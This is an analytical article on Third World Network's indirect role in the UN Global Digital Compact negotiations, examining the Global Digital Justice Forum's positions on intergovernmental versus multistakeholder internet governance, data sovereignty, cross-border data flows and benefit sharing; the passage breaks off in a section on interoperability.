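# Third World Network and the UN Global Digital Compact

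## Third World Network, the Compact and the record of positions

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is an agreement among United Nations (UN) member states on digital cooperation, data and artificial intelligence. They adopted it on 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, as one of two annexes to the broader Pact for the Future. Only governments negotiated the text, though the UN asked companies, technical experts and civil society groups for their views. Third World Network (TWN), a research and advocacy organisation based in Penang, Malaysia, took part indirectly. It reported on the talks about the Pact and belonged to a coalition that lobbied over the Compact from 2023. TWN seems to have written very little about the Compact in its own name, so working out its position means checking whose views each document states.

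### The organisation and its bulletin

Third World Network (TWN) grew out of a conference organised by the Consumers' Association of Penang in November 1984, with more than a hundred participants from 21 countries. TWN says its founders wanted above all to strengthen cooperation among civil society groups in the South. It is a non-profit company with 47 staff, and it groups its priorities under environment, public health and economics. Digital governance is not a listed priority; the closest are trade and investment agreements, intellectual property and technology transfer, and "new/emerging technologies", which TWN groups with biosafety. It writes for government decision-makers, civil society and the public, and gives developing countries direct research support in the climate negotiations.

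TWN publishes a bulletin, SUNS (the South-North Development Monitor), every working day in Geneva. It describes SUNS as a source on international negotiations "from the Southern perspective" and sells it to governments, diplomatic missions, NGOs and research institutions. SUNS (2026) reached issue 10,498 on 6 August 2026, with Chee Yoke Ling as chief editor and Kanaga Raja as editor.

The TWN Info Service reissues SUNS articles by subject on TWN's website, usually within about a day. A report that appears in both places is therefore a single piece of evidence. For example, an article by Raja that ran in SUNS on 3 May 2024 went out on 4 May in the Info Service's series on UN sustainable development.

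### The Compact and its drafts

The Compact has only political force. *Recommendations on the implementation of the Global Digital Compact*, written for the communication rights organisation WACC, calls it a non-binding international agreement. States do not ratify it, and no court can enforce it.

Its five objectives took shape in the first full draft, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running chronicle of the negotiations:

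1. Close the digital divide and speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.
2. Help more people and countries take part in the digital economy.
3. Keep online spaces open to everyone and protect the people who use them.
4. Make the international rules on data fairer.
5. Steer new technologies such as AI so that they benefit humanity.

The wording of the Compact's objectives changed during the talks. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* shows that the revised draft widened the second objective to cover "benefits from" the digital economy and added a reference to human rights to the third.

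The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, had already addressed many of these issues. Its texts assign roles in internet governance to governments, companies and civil society. The summit also led to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting for discussion that makes no rules, and to "enhanced cooperation", a promised process through which governments would act on equal terms on international internet policy. Bot Populi's *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook* (2024) recounts that two working groups on enhanced cooperation disbanded without consensus. CADE's *GDJF calls for rights-based data governance, accountability in AI* (2025) summarises the twenty-year review of WSIS, which the UN scheduled for 2025. Civil society groups tended to plan for the Compact and the review together.

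The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed the Compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–23 September 2024* (2024) records that in September 2022 the General Assembly decided that states would agree the Pact by consensus, through intergovernmental negotiations, before the summit. Two ambassadors, known as co-facilitators, ran the separate track on the Compact. They came from Rwanda and Sweden until October 2023, when Zambia replaced Rwanda. The first year was spent on consultation, with a call for written inputs, eight thematic sessions known as "deep dives", and a policy brief from the Secretary-General in May 2023. The South Centre's *The Global Digital Compact* (2023), a background paper on those proposals, states that most developing countries lack the infrastructure and capabilities to take full part in the digital transformation.

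Negotiations on a text began in April 2024. The G77 and China, the negotiating group of developing countries, welcomed the first revision in May because the co-facilitators had cut the draft from more than 70 pages to 13 "without much alteration of the substance". The group also said the co-facilitators had tried to include several of its key points.

The opening paragraphs of the successive drafts bear that out to some extent. The opening of the zero draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), refers to closing digital divides without specifying whose. By Rev 1, which Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) reproduces, the negotiators had added a sentence on countries with "pressing development needs and limited resources". In the United Nations' Rev 2 text, they named developing countries in particular and wrote that closing the divides would require "adequate, sufficient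 and predictable means of implementation", which in UN usage means chiefly money, technology and training. TWN's readers in developing-country missions would have wanted these changes, but nothing links the changes to TWN.

Rev 3 followed in the summer, and Bot Populi quoted from a Rev 4 before the summit. On the day of adoption, Russia, Iran and some other states proposed an amendment on national sovereignty and the primacy of intergovernmental deliberation. The Assembly rejected it and adopted the Pact and its annexes by consensus, according to the United Nations (2024).

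### The Global Digital Justice Forum

TWN's clearest link to the Compact is its membership of the Global Digital Justice Forum (the Forum), a civil society coalition. In April 2023 the Forum answered the UN's call with its *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, which names TWN among fifteen members. The others include Oxfam International, the trade union federation Public Services International, the feminist network DAWN, ETC Group and IT for Change, an Indian non-profit that acts as the Forum's secretariat. The submission introduces its list with "including", so the Forum may have had more members.

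The Forum described the text as "co-constructed" by the group over several months of discussion and consultation with communities in the Global South. It then circulated the text among its members' partners, and six outside organisations, including the Latin American community radio groups ALER and FARCO, validated it. TWN is therefore one of the organisations claiming authorship, which is a closer tie than validation. The submission covers eight themes, from connectivity and data protection to AI and a feminist approach to the digital transition. The Forum did not say which member drafted which part, so TWN may have worked hard on the passages about data and development, where its expertise lies, or it may have read a late draft and agreed to be named.

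The later inputs are easier to trace to people. IT for Change's *Global Digital Justice Forum* lists them by date, and the table shows them alongside the stages of the negotiation.

| Stage of the Compact | Date | Forum input | Speaker named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for written inputs | Closed 30 April 2023 | Joint submission, April 2023 | None (written) |
| Thematic deep dives | March to June 2023 | Contributions to seven of the eight | Amay Korjan, Viraj Desai and Merrin Muhammed Ashraf; none for the March session |
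| Outline of possible elements | February 2024 | Statement, 13 February; written input, 8 March | Merrin Muhammed Ashraf |
| Zero draft | 1 April 2024 | Text suggestions, April | None (written) |
| Rev 1 | 15 May 2024 | Statement, 21 May | Merrin Muhammed Ashraf |
| Rev 2 | 26 June 2024 | None listed on the Compact; written input on the Pact, July | None (written) |
| Rev 3 | Before 22 August 2024 | Statement, 22 August | Merrin Muhammed Ashraf |
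| Adoption | 22 September 2024 | None listed | None |

Every speaker named in the catalogue worked for IT for Change, as did the people who represented the Forum at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto in October 2023. Chami (2025), a statement to a UN consultation on the WSIS review, also came from IT for Change. No TWN staff member is listed as a speaker for the Forum on any of these occasions. There is a little doubt because the catalogue names no speaker for the March 2023 deep dive or for a preliminary consultation that February.

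It is less clear whether TWN is still a member. The programme for the Kyoto event, the Internet Governance Forum's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023), lists the same fifteen names, including TWN's. TWN was still working with the coalition in March 2024, when the two organised a strategy meeting with IT for Change and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network of digital rights groups. The meeting took place from 3 to 5 March in Penang, TWN's home city. According to IT for Change's *From WSIS to Now* (2024), the organisers wanted coordinated action on the Compact, the WSIS review "and beyond".

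TWN's membership of the Forum is certain for 2023 and very likely for March 2024, but unconfirmed since then. The Forum met again after Penang, in Johannesburg in February 2025, and the Press Council of South Africa's *Experts gather to work on civil society digital justice strategy* names 23 members and partners who were to take part. It lists nobody from TWN, though it lists someone from the Transnational Institute, another of the original fifteen. The same article dates the Forum's founding to early 2024, which the April 2023 submission rules out. The coalition was also changing by then. In mid-2025 APC described it as a body of dozens of organisations with the WSIS review as its main business. The Forum's 2025 submission to that review, *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations*, describes its members by type.

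### Whose position is it?

A position is TWN's own when TWN itself argues for it. When a TWN journalist reports a speech, the position belongs to the speaker. When the Forum makes a demand and lists TWN as a member, TWN shares the demand but may not have written it or cared about it most. The distinction matters more for TWN than for many organisations because it works closely with governments in the South and publishes much of what they say.

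TWN's own arguments are the strongest evidence of its position, but there are hardly any on the Compact. The best example is on a related subject. TWN published an article by Nithin Ramakrishnan on digital sequence information, meaning genetic sequences stored as data, under a headline that accuses a proposed solution under the UN biodiversity convention of promoting "inequitable extraction of data". The headline doesn't quote an ambassador, so it is good evidence that TWN itself distrusts open access to data when the countries of origin get nothing back. But the article is about the biodiversity convention, and the Bot Populi critique, not TWN, adapted it into a case against the Compact's approach to data.

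TWN appears to have published no comparable piece on the Compact, either as a briefing paper or as a signed commentary in SUNS or its magazine *Third World Resurgence*. The November issue of Third World Network's *Third World Economics* (2024), published two months after the summit, has an article on internet use and "stubborn digital divides" but none with the Compact in its title. This is not very surprising given TWN's priorities, and it is not evidence of either approval or hostility.

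News reports are far more common. *UN: "Pact for the Future" must respond to Global South's expectations* (Raja, 2024), published in SUNS, gives a long account of a statement by Adonia Ayebare, Uganda's ambassador, who spoke for the G77 and China at closed consultations in April. Ayebare asked for debt relief, technology transfer and a narrower digital divide, and wanted an outcome that respected "the intergovernmental decision-making in the United Nations". The article reports these requests without endorsing them, so they should not be counted as TWN's own demands. It is equally neutral in reporting a speech by the European Union's ambassador, Stavros Lambrinidis, who warned against "re-litigating the past". The article is about the Pact and never mentions the Compact.

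Such reports give the G77 the headline and most of the space, as Raja (2024) does in *UN: Global order under threat by a retreat from multilateralism*, a January report on the group's summit in Kampala. TWN's editors evidently think their readers should know what the G77 wants, and are probably sympathetic to it, but the coverage cannot show that TWN backs any particular demand. The same caution applies to Raja's report on the adoption of the Pact in September 2024, which names the Compact but consists largely of quotation.

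Joint positions fall between the two. In its 2023 submission, the Forum urged states to reject the "equal footing" model, in which companies have the same standing as governments in making digital policy. TWN is named on the text, which the group says it wrote together, and no public dissent from TWN is on record. It is therefore reasonable to say that TWN supported this demand as a member of the Forum, though "TWN argued" would claim too much. The Forum's 2024 statements are weaker evidence of TWN's position, because IT for Change staff delivered them and the Forum's account of joint drafting covers only the 2023 text. The Penang meeting is weaker still. Finlay (2024) drew on its discussions for some "tentative" points on digital justice in a report for the yearbook GISWatch, but those are one writer's reading of a conversation among many organisations.

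Members of the Forum were free to speak for themselves, and at least one did. Two days before the Compact was adopted, ETC Group published *Corporate Capture of the UN Summit of the Future* (2024) under its own name, attacking the Compact and accusing technology companies of using the summit to pose as saviours. TWN seems to have published nothing similar.

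## Who should make the rules: governments or all stakeholders

In rejecting the "equal footing" model, the Forum takes a position on who should decide the rules for the internet, data and AI. In intergovernmental decision-making, states decide and others may give their views. The UN General Assembly works this way, and so did the negotiations on the Compact. In multistakeholder governance, companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. Taking part can mean anything from joining an open discussion to sharing in the decision, so the term doesn't specify who has the final say. Equal-footing multistakeholderism is the version in which companies have the same standing as governments, including when the participants settle public policy. People on both sides often confuse it with multistakeholder governance in general.

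### What the World Summit agreed

Both camps appeal to WSIS. In paragraph 48 of the Geneva Declaration of Principles (2003), states called for the internet to be managed internationally in a "multilateral, transparent and democratic" way. They also wanted companies, civil society and international organisations to have "full involvement" alongside governments. They reaffirmed this in the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). Each camp can quote part of this wording in its favour, because "multilateral" usually means among states, while "full involvement" suggests something wider.

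The Tunis Agenda is more specific about roles, treating authority over internet-related public policy as "the sovereign right of States" and giving companies an important part in technical and economic development. In paragraph 69, states recognised a need for enhanced cooperation so that governments could carry out their roles in international internet policy "on an equal footing", though not in day-to-day technical operations. This refers to equality among governments. Many developing countries objected at the time to the special position of the United States in the system of internet names and addresses. The Forum uses "equal footing" to mean equality between companies and governments, which makes the debate harder to follow.

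Paragraph 70 gives enhanced cooperation one concrete task, which is to develop global principles on public policy for "critical Internet resources", chiefly domain names and IP addresses, "using relevant international organizations". States gave the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) a convener, twelve functions and a deadline for its first meeting, but they named no council, voting rule or secretariat for enhanced cooperation.

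### Why enhanced cooperation never happened

The Secretary-General began consultations in 2006, as the Tunis Agenda required, and by 2009 the UN was compiling reports from organisations on what they had done. But no one had agreed on what would count as success. A 2026 BTW Media analysis attributes the failure mainly to the original wording, which let governments with opposite aims sign the same text.

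The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) set up a working group in 2013 to address this question. According to BTW Media, replies to the group's questionnaire fell into roughly three categories. Some respondents thought enhanced cooperation was already happening across many institutions and needed no central body. Others wanted existing institutions to give governments a fuller role, and a third group wanted a new intergovernmental mechanism. All three groups could cite the Tunis Agenda in support of their positions.

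A second group met five times between September 2016 and January 2018. It had 22 member states and 20 members from companies, civil society, the technical and academic communities and international organisations. CSTD's *Report of the Chair of the Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2018) records that the group received 37 written contributions and still could not agree on the nature, objectives or scope of the process. One of the main disagreements was over whether to create a new institution. The group sent no recommendations to the Commission.

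There was also some bad faith, or at least a strong suspicion of it. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) pointed out that some of those who insisted on transparent and inclusive forums for internet governance also wanted to move discussions to the World Trade Organization, whose negotiations are neither. The two sides had unequal reasons to compromise, since a government that was content with existing arrangements lost nothing if the talks collapsed.

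The twenty-year review of WSIS in December 2025 changed little. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, a commentary on the talks, says some governments tried to create a governmental track inside the IGF with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Supporters of the IGF refused. As a compromise, a late draft, the United Nations' *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), asks the IGF to work on a segment for dialogue among governments, "open to the participation of all stakeholders". The same draft reaffirms enhanced cooperation and makes the IGF permanent. States adopted the final outcome on 17 December without creating an institution for enhanced cooperation. The G77 and China complained that governments had gained no larger role.

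### The 2021 letter and TWN's signature

The campaign against equal footing was under way before the Forum made its submission. In 2020 the Secretary-General published a *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* that included a "strategic and empowered" high-level multistakeholder body, linked to the IGF. On 8 March 2021 a group of civil society organisations asked him to shelve it. ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance* reproduces their letter. (ALAI, the Latin American Information Agency, was one of the signatories.)

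The signatories objected that company and government nominees would sit on the body as equals, and that it would rely mostly on private money. They feared it would take over the policy role that WSIS had reserved for enhanced cooperation. They asked the Secretary-General to limit "digital cooperation" to running programmes and hosting dialogue, and to start a formal consultation on a democratic system for global digital governance.

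TWN signed the letter but was not among the sixteen organisations that launched it. Just Net Coalition's *Más de 170 entidades de la sociedad civil se oponen*, the Spanish version, lists TWN as number 17, the first of the later endorsers. Seven of the sixteen, including IT for Change, ETC Group and DAWN, were later on the Forum's list of members. TWN's signature is better evidence of its own view than most of what the Forum published later, because TWN put its name to a short text about this one issue. But the signature doesn't show that TWN wrote any of the letter, and the letter is about the *Roadmap*, not the Compact.

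The letter's signatories quoted the *Roadmap* accurately but concluded more than the quotations support. The body was to "address urgent issues" and pass recommendations from the IGF to the "appropriate normative and decision-making forum", which implies that somebody else would decide. The signatories argued, in effect, that because no other UN body makes digital policy, the new body's recommendations would be taken as the global norm. That prediction is reasonable, but the quotations don't establish it. Their charge of "pay to play" is weaker because it relies on a remark by an IGF working group that senior members might have more incentive to fund the secretariat, "without making this a requirement at all".

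The Secretary-General later set up a Leadership Panel for the IGF, the nearest thing to the body the letter opposed. States welcomed the panel in the December 2025 draft.

### The Forum's argument, premise by premise

The Forum built on the letter in its 2023 submission and in the statement by the Global Digital Justice Forum (2024) that February. Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Companies have a conflict of interest when they help to write rules about themselves.
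2. An equal seat gives them power over public policy without a public mandate.
3. WSIS left public policy to states.
4. The IGF, where everyone sits together, cannot decide anything.
5. Governments therefore need a new mechanism, separate from the IGF, with strong public participation.

Companies have a clear conflict of interest on tax, competition and liability. The conflict is much less clear for technical standards, where companies employ many of the people who understand the problem and usually want their networks to connect. Governments also have conflicts of interest, most obviously over surveillance. Companies that lost their seats could still lobby governments. CircleID recounts that in December 2025, when the United States indicated that it would probably call for a vote on the WSIS review, leading US technology organisations, which had no seat in the negotiations, wrote to the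 State Department in support of the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. The United States did not call the vote. It is unclear whether the letter was the reason.

The point about mandates is sound for companies, since their boards answer to shareholders. But it also applies to the Global Digital Justice Forum, whose members were not chosen by any electorate, and to the many governments at the UN that have never won a free election. The Forum's position is consistent if it wants civil society to have a voice but not a vote, which seems to be its view. In 2023 it asked for "participation of people in agenda-setting" and a "strong and central role" for civil society, while acknowledging "the legitimate role of governments in digital policymaking". It did not explain what would happen when governments heard civil society's views and then ignored them.

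The Forum is mostly right about WSIS, which supports the claim that governments have a special role but did not order them to build a new body. The Tunis Agenda calls for "development of public policy by governments in consultation with all stakeholders", which is close to the Forum's position. But it also defines internet governance as something that governments, companies and civil society develop "in their respective roles", and it calls for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels". BTW Media reads the Geneva text as recognising states' authority over policy without naming a final decision-maker. The 2021 signatories described a governments-led UN "body/mechanism/framework" as "mandated by the WSIS", but the Tunis Agenda provides only for a process that "could envisage" new mechanisms "where justified".

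States made the IGF "non-binding" and gave it no oversight function, so it cannot impose rules on anyone. But they did allow it to make recommendations "where appropriate", which the signatories of the 2021 letter overlooked when they wrote that it had no means of making any.

Even if all of this is true, it doesn't show that a new mechanism is needed. Governments could give more work to the General Assembly or CSTD, an option the second working group discussed. There is also little reason to expect strong public participation in a body that governments control. Non-state actors could not attend the final WSIS negotiations in 2025. Even members of the official sounding board, which the two ambassadors chairing the talks supported, could not observe silently in the room.

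The Forum also wanted governments in charge because it objected to more soft law, meaning non-binding rules, and only states can make treaties. In 2023 it proposed replacing voluntary guidance with binding standards on interoperability, security and data protection. These would be written into the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency. The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, by contrast, was willing to start with guidance. In an April commentary it welcomed the zero draft's proposals for UN guidance on data and AI, including an advisory service on human rights and technology, partly because a binding agreement was unlikely soon. The fate of enhanced cooperation suggests that the South Centre judged better what was achievable. Guidance now would not rule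 out a treaty later, although companies that find guidance acceptable may then see less need for a treaty.

### What TWN reported from the G77

TWN's May 2024 article reports the views of the G77 and China rather than TWN's own. Raja quotes the group as wanting the Pact for the Future "agreed by consensus through intergovernmental negotiations". Its speaker, Ambassador Ayebare, also wanted the two ambassadors running the talks to base the next draft on states' statements and written submissions. He warned against using the summit to present countries with a *fait accompli* or to change earlier General Assembly agreements that mattered to developing countries.

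These demands concern how states should negotiate the Pact. They do not mention companies, the IGF or enhanced cooperation, so they do not by themselves imply the Forum's position. A government could insist on line-by-line negotiation at the UN and still be willing to leave domain names to engineers. The article also reports the European Union's view that the digital world "needs to be effectively regulated", so the two groups were not divided over whether to regulate.

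### Objections and replies

The best-known objection came from members of the technical community, who wrote in *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (1 July 2024) that some proposals for the Compact could be read to "mandate more centralized governance". They pointed to two voluntary standards bodies, the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, whose open processes produced much of the internet and the web. They argued that the internet has no centre of control and that imposing a hierarchy on its technical workings would damage it. They also complained that people outside government had only weak ways to take part in the negotiations.

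The Global Digital Justice Forum, in a rejoinder that APC published, called talk of a government takeover "misplaced and alarmist". It pointed out that the draft told governments to work with companies, civil society and technical experts "within their respective roles". It argued that the market had failed to connect half the world and that public investment in access was not a takeover. It described the letter's "bottom-up, collaborative and inclusive" internet as an aspiration, given the power of the big platforms. It largely agreed with the technologists on consultation, and said it would have liked much more of it.

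The rejoinder is convincing about the draft it quotes, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), which states that "our cooperation will be multistakeholder". But Rev 3 is dated 11 July, ten days after the letter, so it cannot show that the technologists had misread the earlier drafts. The Forum's own programme gave them more cause for worry than the Compact did, because its proposed treaty, with binding standards on network technology, would move some of the engineers' work to governments. The Forum was more restrained on domain names. It wanted ICANN, the US-incorporated organisation that coordinates them, to become an international entity "akin to the Red Cross", which would free it from US jurisdiction without putting it under government control.

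APC took a middle position. Before the zero draft, it said that multilateral and multistakeholder approaches "are both needed" because digital governance happens in many places. The practical disagreement is over the IGF, which APC wanted to "bridge the gap" between discussion and decision-making. The signatories of the 2021 letter had treated any such move as the IGF encroaching on the role of governments.

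A more serious worry is what governments would do with the power. States that censor their citizens would have the same vote as other states in a new intergovernmental body. The Forum recognized this danger. In 2023 it wanted international rules to protect encryption and to treat compulsory client-side scanning, in which software checks messages on the user's own device, as a disproportionate violation of privacy. In February 2024 it asked for checks on "state excesses". These safeguards would bind governments only if governments agreed to them. States do sometimes accept such language, but the December 2025 draft, in which they stressed the importance of refraining from internet shutdowns, is not binding.

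Strong states might also dominate intergovernmental talks. BTW Media notes that rich governments can afford specialists to follow every process, while in a small administration the same few officials may cover telecoms, cybersecurity and trade. Giving every state a seat in a single venue would not close this gap, but it might help a little, since one venue is easier to follow than a dozen. The present arrangements favour those with more resources at least as much.

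The most recent defence of the multistakeholder model came partly from members of the Forum. In July 2026, civil society groups, academics and individual experts wrote to the head of the ITU about its new AI for Good Global Commission, which had little or no civil society or academic representation. ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* describes the multistakeholder model as "a defining principle of Internet governance" and a legacy of WSIS. APC and IT for Change signed it. TWN is not listed as a signatory, but this is little evidence of its views because many groups did not sign.

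IT for Change's signature is compatible with the 2021 letter, though it looks odd beside it. The 2026 signatories asked for more civil society seats on a commission that they thought had too few, and they referred to each group's "respective roles and responsibilities". They did not ask for companies to have an equal vote on public policy. Still, they called industry an "indispensable" participant, and it's hard to imagine that word in the 2021 letter.

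### What the Forum does and does not reject

In August 2024 the Forum itself asked for a "democratic, multistakeholder approach", but it had not changed its position. In a statement on Rev 3 that month, according to IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024), it criticised the draft for "sidestepping the WSIS mandate".

The 2021 letter best shows how these positions fit together. Its signatories accepted that companies and governments could sit as equals on the IGF's advisory group, because that group mainly plans the programme of an annual meeting. They objected to equal standing on a body with a role in policy. In February 2024 the Forum applied a similar test to the Secretary-General's idea of a "networked multilateral arrangement", which it could accept if it had a "clear separation of roles, responsibilities, and powers". So the Forum accepts multistakeholder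 discussion and consultation, but rejects equal standing for companies when public policy is decided.

Many bodies fall somewhere between discussing policy and deciding it. They choose which problems get attention and draft the text that governments later adopt, so a company with a seat at that stage may not need a vote to influence the result. The 2021 signatories would probably keep companies out of such bodies. The Forum's position is less clear by August 2024, when it was praising a draft that listed governments and companies together as having "roles and responsibilities".

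### Russia's amendment

Russia's amendment to the Pact is a harder test because it began with a demand close to the Forum's own. In the United Nations' *Amendment to draft resolution A/79/L.2* (2024), Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria proposed that states reaffirm that the UN "shall be driven by intergovernmental decision-making process". The same sentence said that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

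The Republic of the Congo opposed the amendment on behalf of Africa's 54 states, and the Assembly voted on an African motion to take no action on it. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reports that 143 states voted to set the amendment aside, 7 voted against and 15 abstained. According to Al Jazeera's *What's the UN's new 'Pact for the Future'*, Russia's deputy foreign minister complained that the ambassadors in charge of the text had ignored the country's requests for intergovernmental negotiations.

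The Forum could have agreed with the first half of the amendment, at least for digital policy, since in 2023 it had asked for respect for state sovereignty on internet-related public policy. The second half, the non-intervention clause, conflicted with the Forum's position. The Forum wanted governments to make binding rules that would restrain both companies and governments, including on encryption and privacy, and a government could invoke the clause against such rules. The amendment also offered nothing to civil society, which the Forum wanted closely involved.

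The vote is weak evidence of whether developing countries want intergovernmental decision-making. The G77 had asked in April for it to be respected, yet only seven states voted to keep the amendment under consideration. Some of the 143 may have disliked the non-intervention clause, and others may have refused to reopen a finished text on the day of its adoption.

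## Demands on data, artificial intelligence and finance

The Forum also made demands about what digital rules should contain, which it set out in its 2023 submission and pressed on the negotiators during 2024. These are joint positions, attributable to TWN mainly because it was a member of the Forum in 2023. However, TWN's staff or editors have themselves made much the same arguments about source code and the risks of AI.

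### Who holds data sovereignty

Data sovereignty is the claimed right of states, peoples and communities to control their data and benefit from it. In 2023 the Global Digital Justice Forum said that states should have "policy autonomy" to design their own data laws, and that peoples had a "sovereign right" to govern their data resources. It tied the peoples' right to economic and social rights and to the state's duty to promote development. The Forum also said that communities should "steward" their data and, in another passage, that they should own it.

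The Forum wanted these collective rights in addition to individual privacy because much of the value of data, and some of the harm, comes from combining many people's records. A company can train a diagnostic model on a million patients' records, though any one of them is worth very little to it. Combined records can also help a welfare office profile a whole district without identifying anyone in it.

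The Forum's best example of a community as holder is a Māori licence for language data. It requires anyone who builds a product from a dataset the community helped create to make the product available for community use and return it to the common pool.

States and communities may want opposite things, however. *Data Free Flow with Trust* (Onnoghen-Theophilus, 2025) compares data to a natural resource within a nation's territory, to be used for the development of the state and its peoples. A government with power over data as a national resource could sell villagers' health records against their wishes and call the sale an exercise of data sovereignty. It could also simply want control. In China, according to United Nations University's *Regulating Cross Border Data Flows* (2023), a company had to pass a security assessment or obtain a certificate before sending personal data abroad, though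 the government eased the rules in September 2023. Such checks do not in themselves give the people whose data is collected any share of the benefits.

Governments also give data away. *AI will not save the South*, an article by Leterme that TWN republished in its magazine, quotes Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change on "AI partnerships" that give multinational companies easy access to citizens' data. The Forum saw this danger and wanted governments to separate the regulators who protect personal data from the bodies that manage shared data pools. It also listed a right to take part in decisions about data. But it proposed no procedure for a community to overrule its own government, so in practice the state would probably exercise the right for everyone.

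The negotiators moved away from collective claims as they revised the text. In Rev 1 they promised "data commons" to support "states, communities, groups and individuals". In Rev 2 this became "open data initiatives" for "all stakeholders". The data sections of Rev 1, Rev 2 and Rev 3 do not mention data sovereignty.

### The case against unrestricted data flows

The Global Digital Justice Forum argued that unrestricted data flows let a few companies take most of the profit. A platform collects data in dozens of countries, processes it wherever it has computers and engineers, and sells the resulting services back to the countries that supplied the data. In a February 2024 statement, the Forum complained that this made these countries "mere providers of raw data" who then had to pay for the results (Global Digital Justice Forum, 2024).

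An introduction signed "The Editors" in Third World Network's magazine, *Third World Resurgence No 359* (2024), similarly says that developing countries supply data in abundance, "for nothing, most of the time". According to the masthead, views in the magazine are not necessarily TWN's, but an introduction from the editors is about as close as the magazine comes to stating TWN's own position.

In another statement that February, the Global Digital Justice Forum called for a binding global regime based on "data flows with human rights and equity". The Forum did not ask governments to keep all data at home, but wanted each to be free to choose. Trade agreements can remove that freedom. Rules modelled on the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) restrict governments' power to regulate data flows or require local storage, according to the South Centre paper *The Digital Trade Data Heist*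 (2026). The paper compares these rules with those of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and of the EU–New Zealand agreement. The summary in South Centre's *Cross-border Data Flows* concludes that the USMCA model has the most sweeping constraints and the weakest exceptions.

The Global Digital Justice Forum achieved little on cross-border data flows. All three revisions call them "a critical driver of the digital economy", and in Rev 3 the negotiators added only that data should flow "to mutual benefit". They also weakened the process for agreeing on rules. In Rev 1 they proposed General Assembly talks, starting in the session that opened in September 2024, to reach consensus by 2030 on the storage, use and transfer of data. *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024), the Forum's May input, calls this "a good move". In Rev 2 the talks could wait until the 81st session,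 two years later. In Rev 3 the negotiators gave the subject to a working group under CSTD, which would hold a "multistakeholder dialogue" and report to the Assembly.

There is a good case for open data flows. United Nations University points out that they support joint AI research and let businesses use cloud AI services. A start-up in Nairobi can rent computing power abroad that it could not afford to build. IT for Change's *Facilitation of Safe, Secure, and Trusted Data Flows* therefore goes too far in saying that rules for a frictionless digital market "will only benefit" countries with well-developed digital sectors, though those countries probably gain most.

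Data localisation, meaning a legal duty to store data inside the country, has drawbacks too. Digital Watch's *WS #180 Protecting Internet data flows in trade policy initiatives* summarises a discussion in which Farzaneh Badiei of Digital Medusa pointed to its effects on small network operators and on connectivity. A large platform can pay for a data centre in each country more easily than a small competitor can, so localisation might strengthen the companies that the Forum wants to restrain. Storing data locally also does not give a country the engineers or computers to use it.

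These costs are a stronger argument against blanket localisation than against the Forum's demand. A government could keep hospital and land records in the country and let most commercial data move freely. Bot Populi argues for this sector-by-sector approach in its commentary on Rev 4.

### Benefit sharing: an example

To secure a fairer return, the Forum proposed a UN mechanism modelled on the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement under the UN biodiversity convention. Under the protocol, countries have the right to govern access to their genetic resources, such as medicinal plants, and to receive a fair share of the benefits when others use them. The Forum wanted similar arrangements for "global data public goods", such as the shared health and food datasets that UN bodies create. The mechanism would presumably not cover data that a company collects through its own app, although the Forum separately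 wanted governments to return value to the communities that such data came from.

Suppose public hospitals in a developing country contribute 500,000 anonymised chest X-rays to a shared international dataset, and a foreign company uses them to train a model that detects tuberculosis.

Under open data flows, the company downloads the images for free, trains the model on its own computers and offers the health ministry a licence at the market price. The country keeps its X-rays, and its patients may get faster diagnoses, but it has no claim on the profits and its engineers learn nothing.

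Under benefit sharing, the company has to agree terms before it gets the images. It might give public hospitals a free licence and pay a share of its other sales into a health fund. If communities as well as the state held rights in the data, people from the districts that supplied the X-rays would help to decide how to spend the money. (The Forum did not specify any terms, so these are only illustrations.)

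The second arrangement is better for the country if the company accepts it. But the company might use free X-rays from elsewhere, and then the country gets no money and perhaps a model that works less well on its patients. If the company combines images from thirty countries, somebody has to decide how much each contributed, and there is no agreed method.

*Cross Border Data Flows* (2022), a brief from the UN Capital Development Fund, points out that data is not scarce in the way that goods are. When a company copies hospitals' X-rays, the hospitals keep the X-rays but lose a chance to bargain over them. This makes "extraction" a misleading comparison with mining, although the lost bargain may still be worth a great deal.

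Another difficulty is that the Nagoya Protocol's rules on physical samples are easy to avoid. TWN's article on digital sequence information, which Bot Populi adapted for its commentary, concerns an international network of databases that gives anyone free and anonymous access to genetic sequences. Drug companies can therefore use a sequence without dealing with the country the organism came from. This supports TWN's distrust of open access, but it also means that the Forum chose as its model an agreement that open data had already undermined. A scheme for health data would need to control access at the database, which would make work harder for researchers as well as companies.

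Neither Rev 1 nor Rev 2 proposed talks on benefit sharing for data. In Rev 3, negotiators allowed the working group's recommendations to include "considerations of sharing the benefits of data", but did not commit anyone to sharing them.

### Interoperability as a substitute for policy

Interoperability is the ability of different systems to work together, as when two hospitals can open each other's X-rays. The term became more prominent during the negotiations. The zero draft's objective was "equitable international data governance". By Rev 3, the objective had lost the word "international" and become "responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance approaches".

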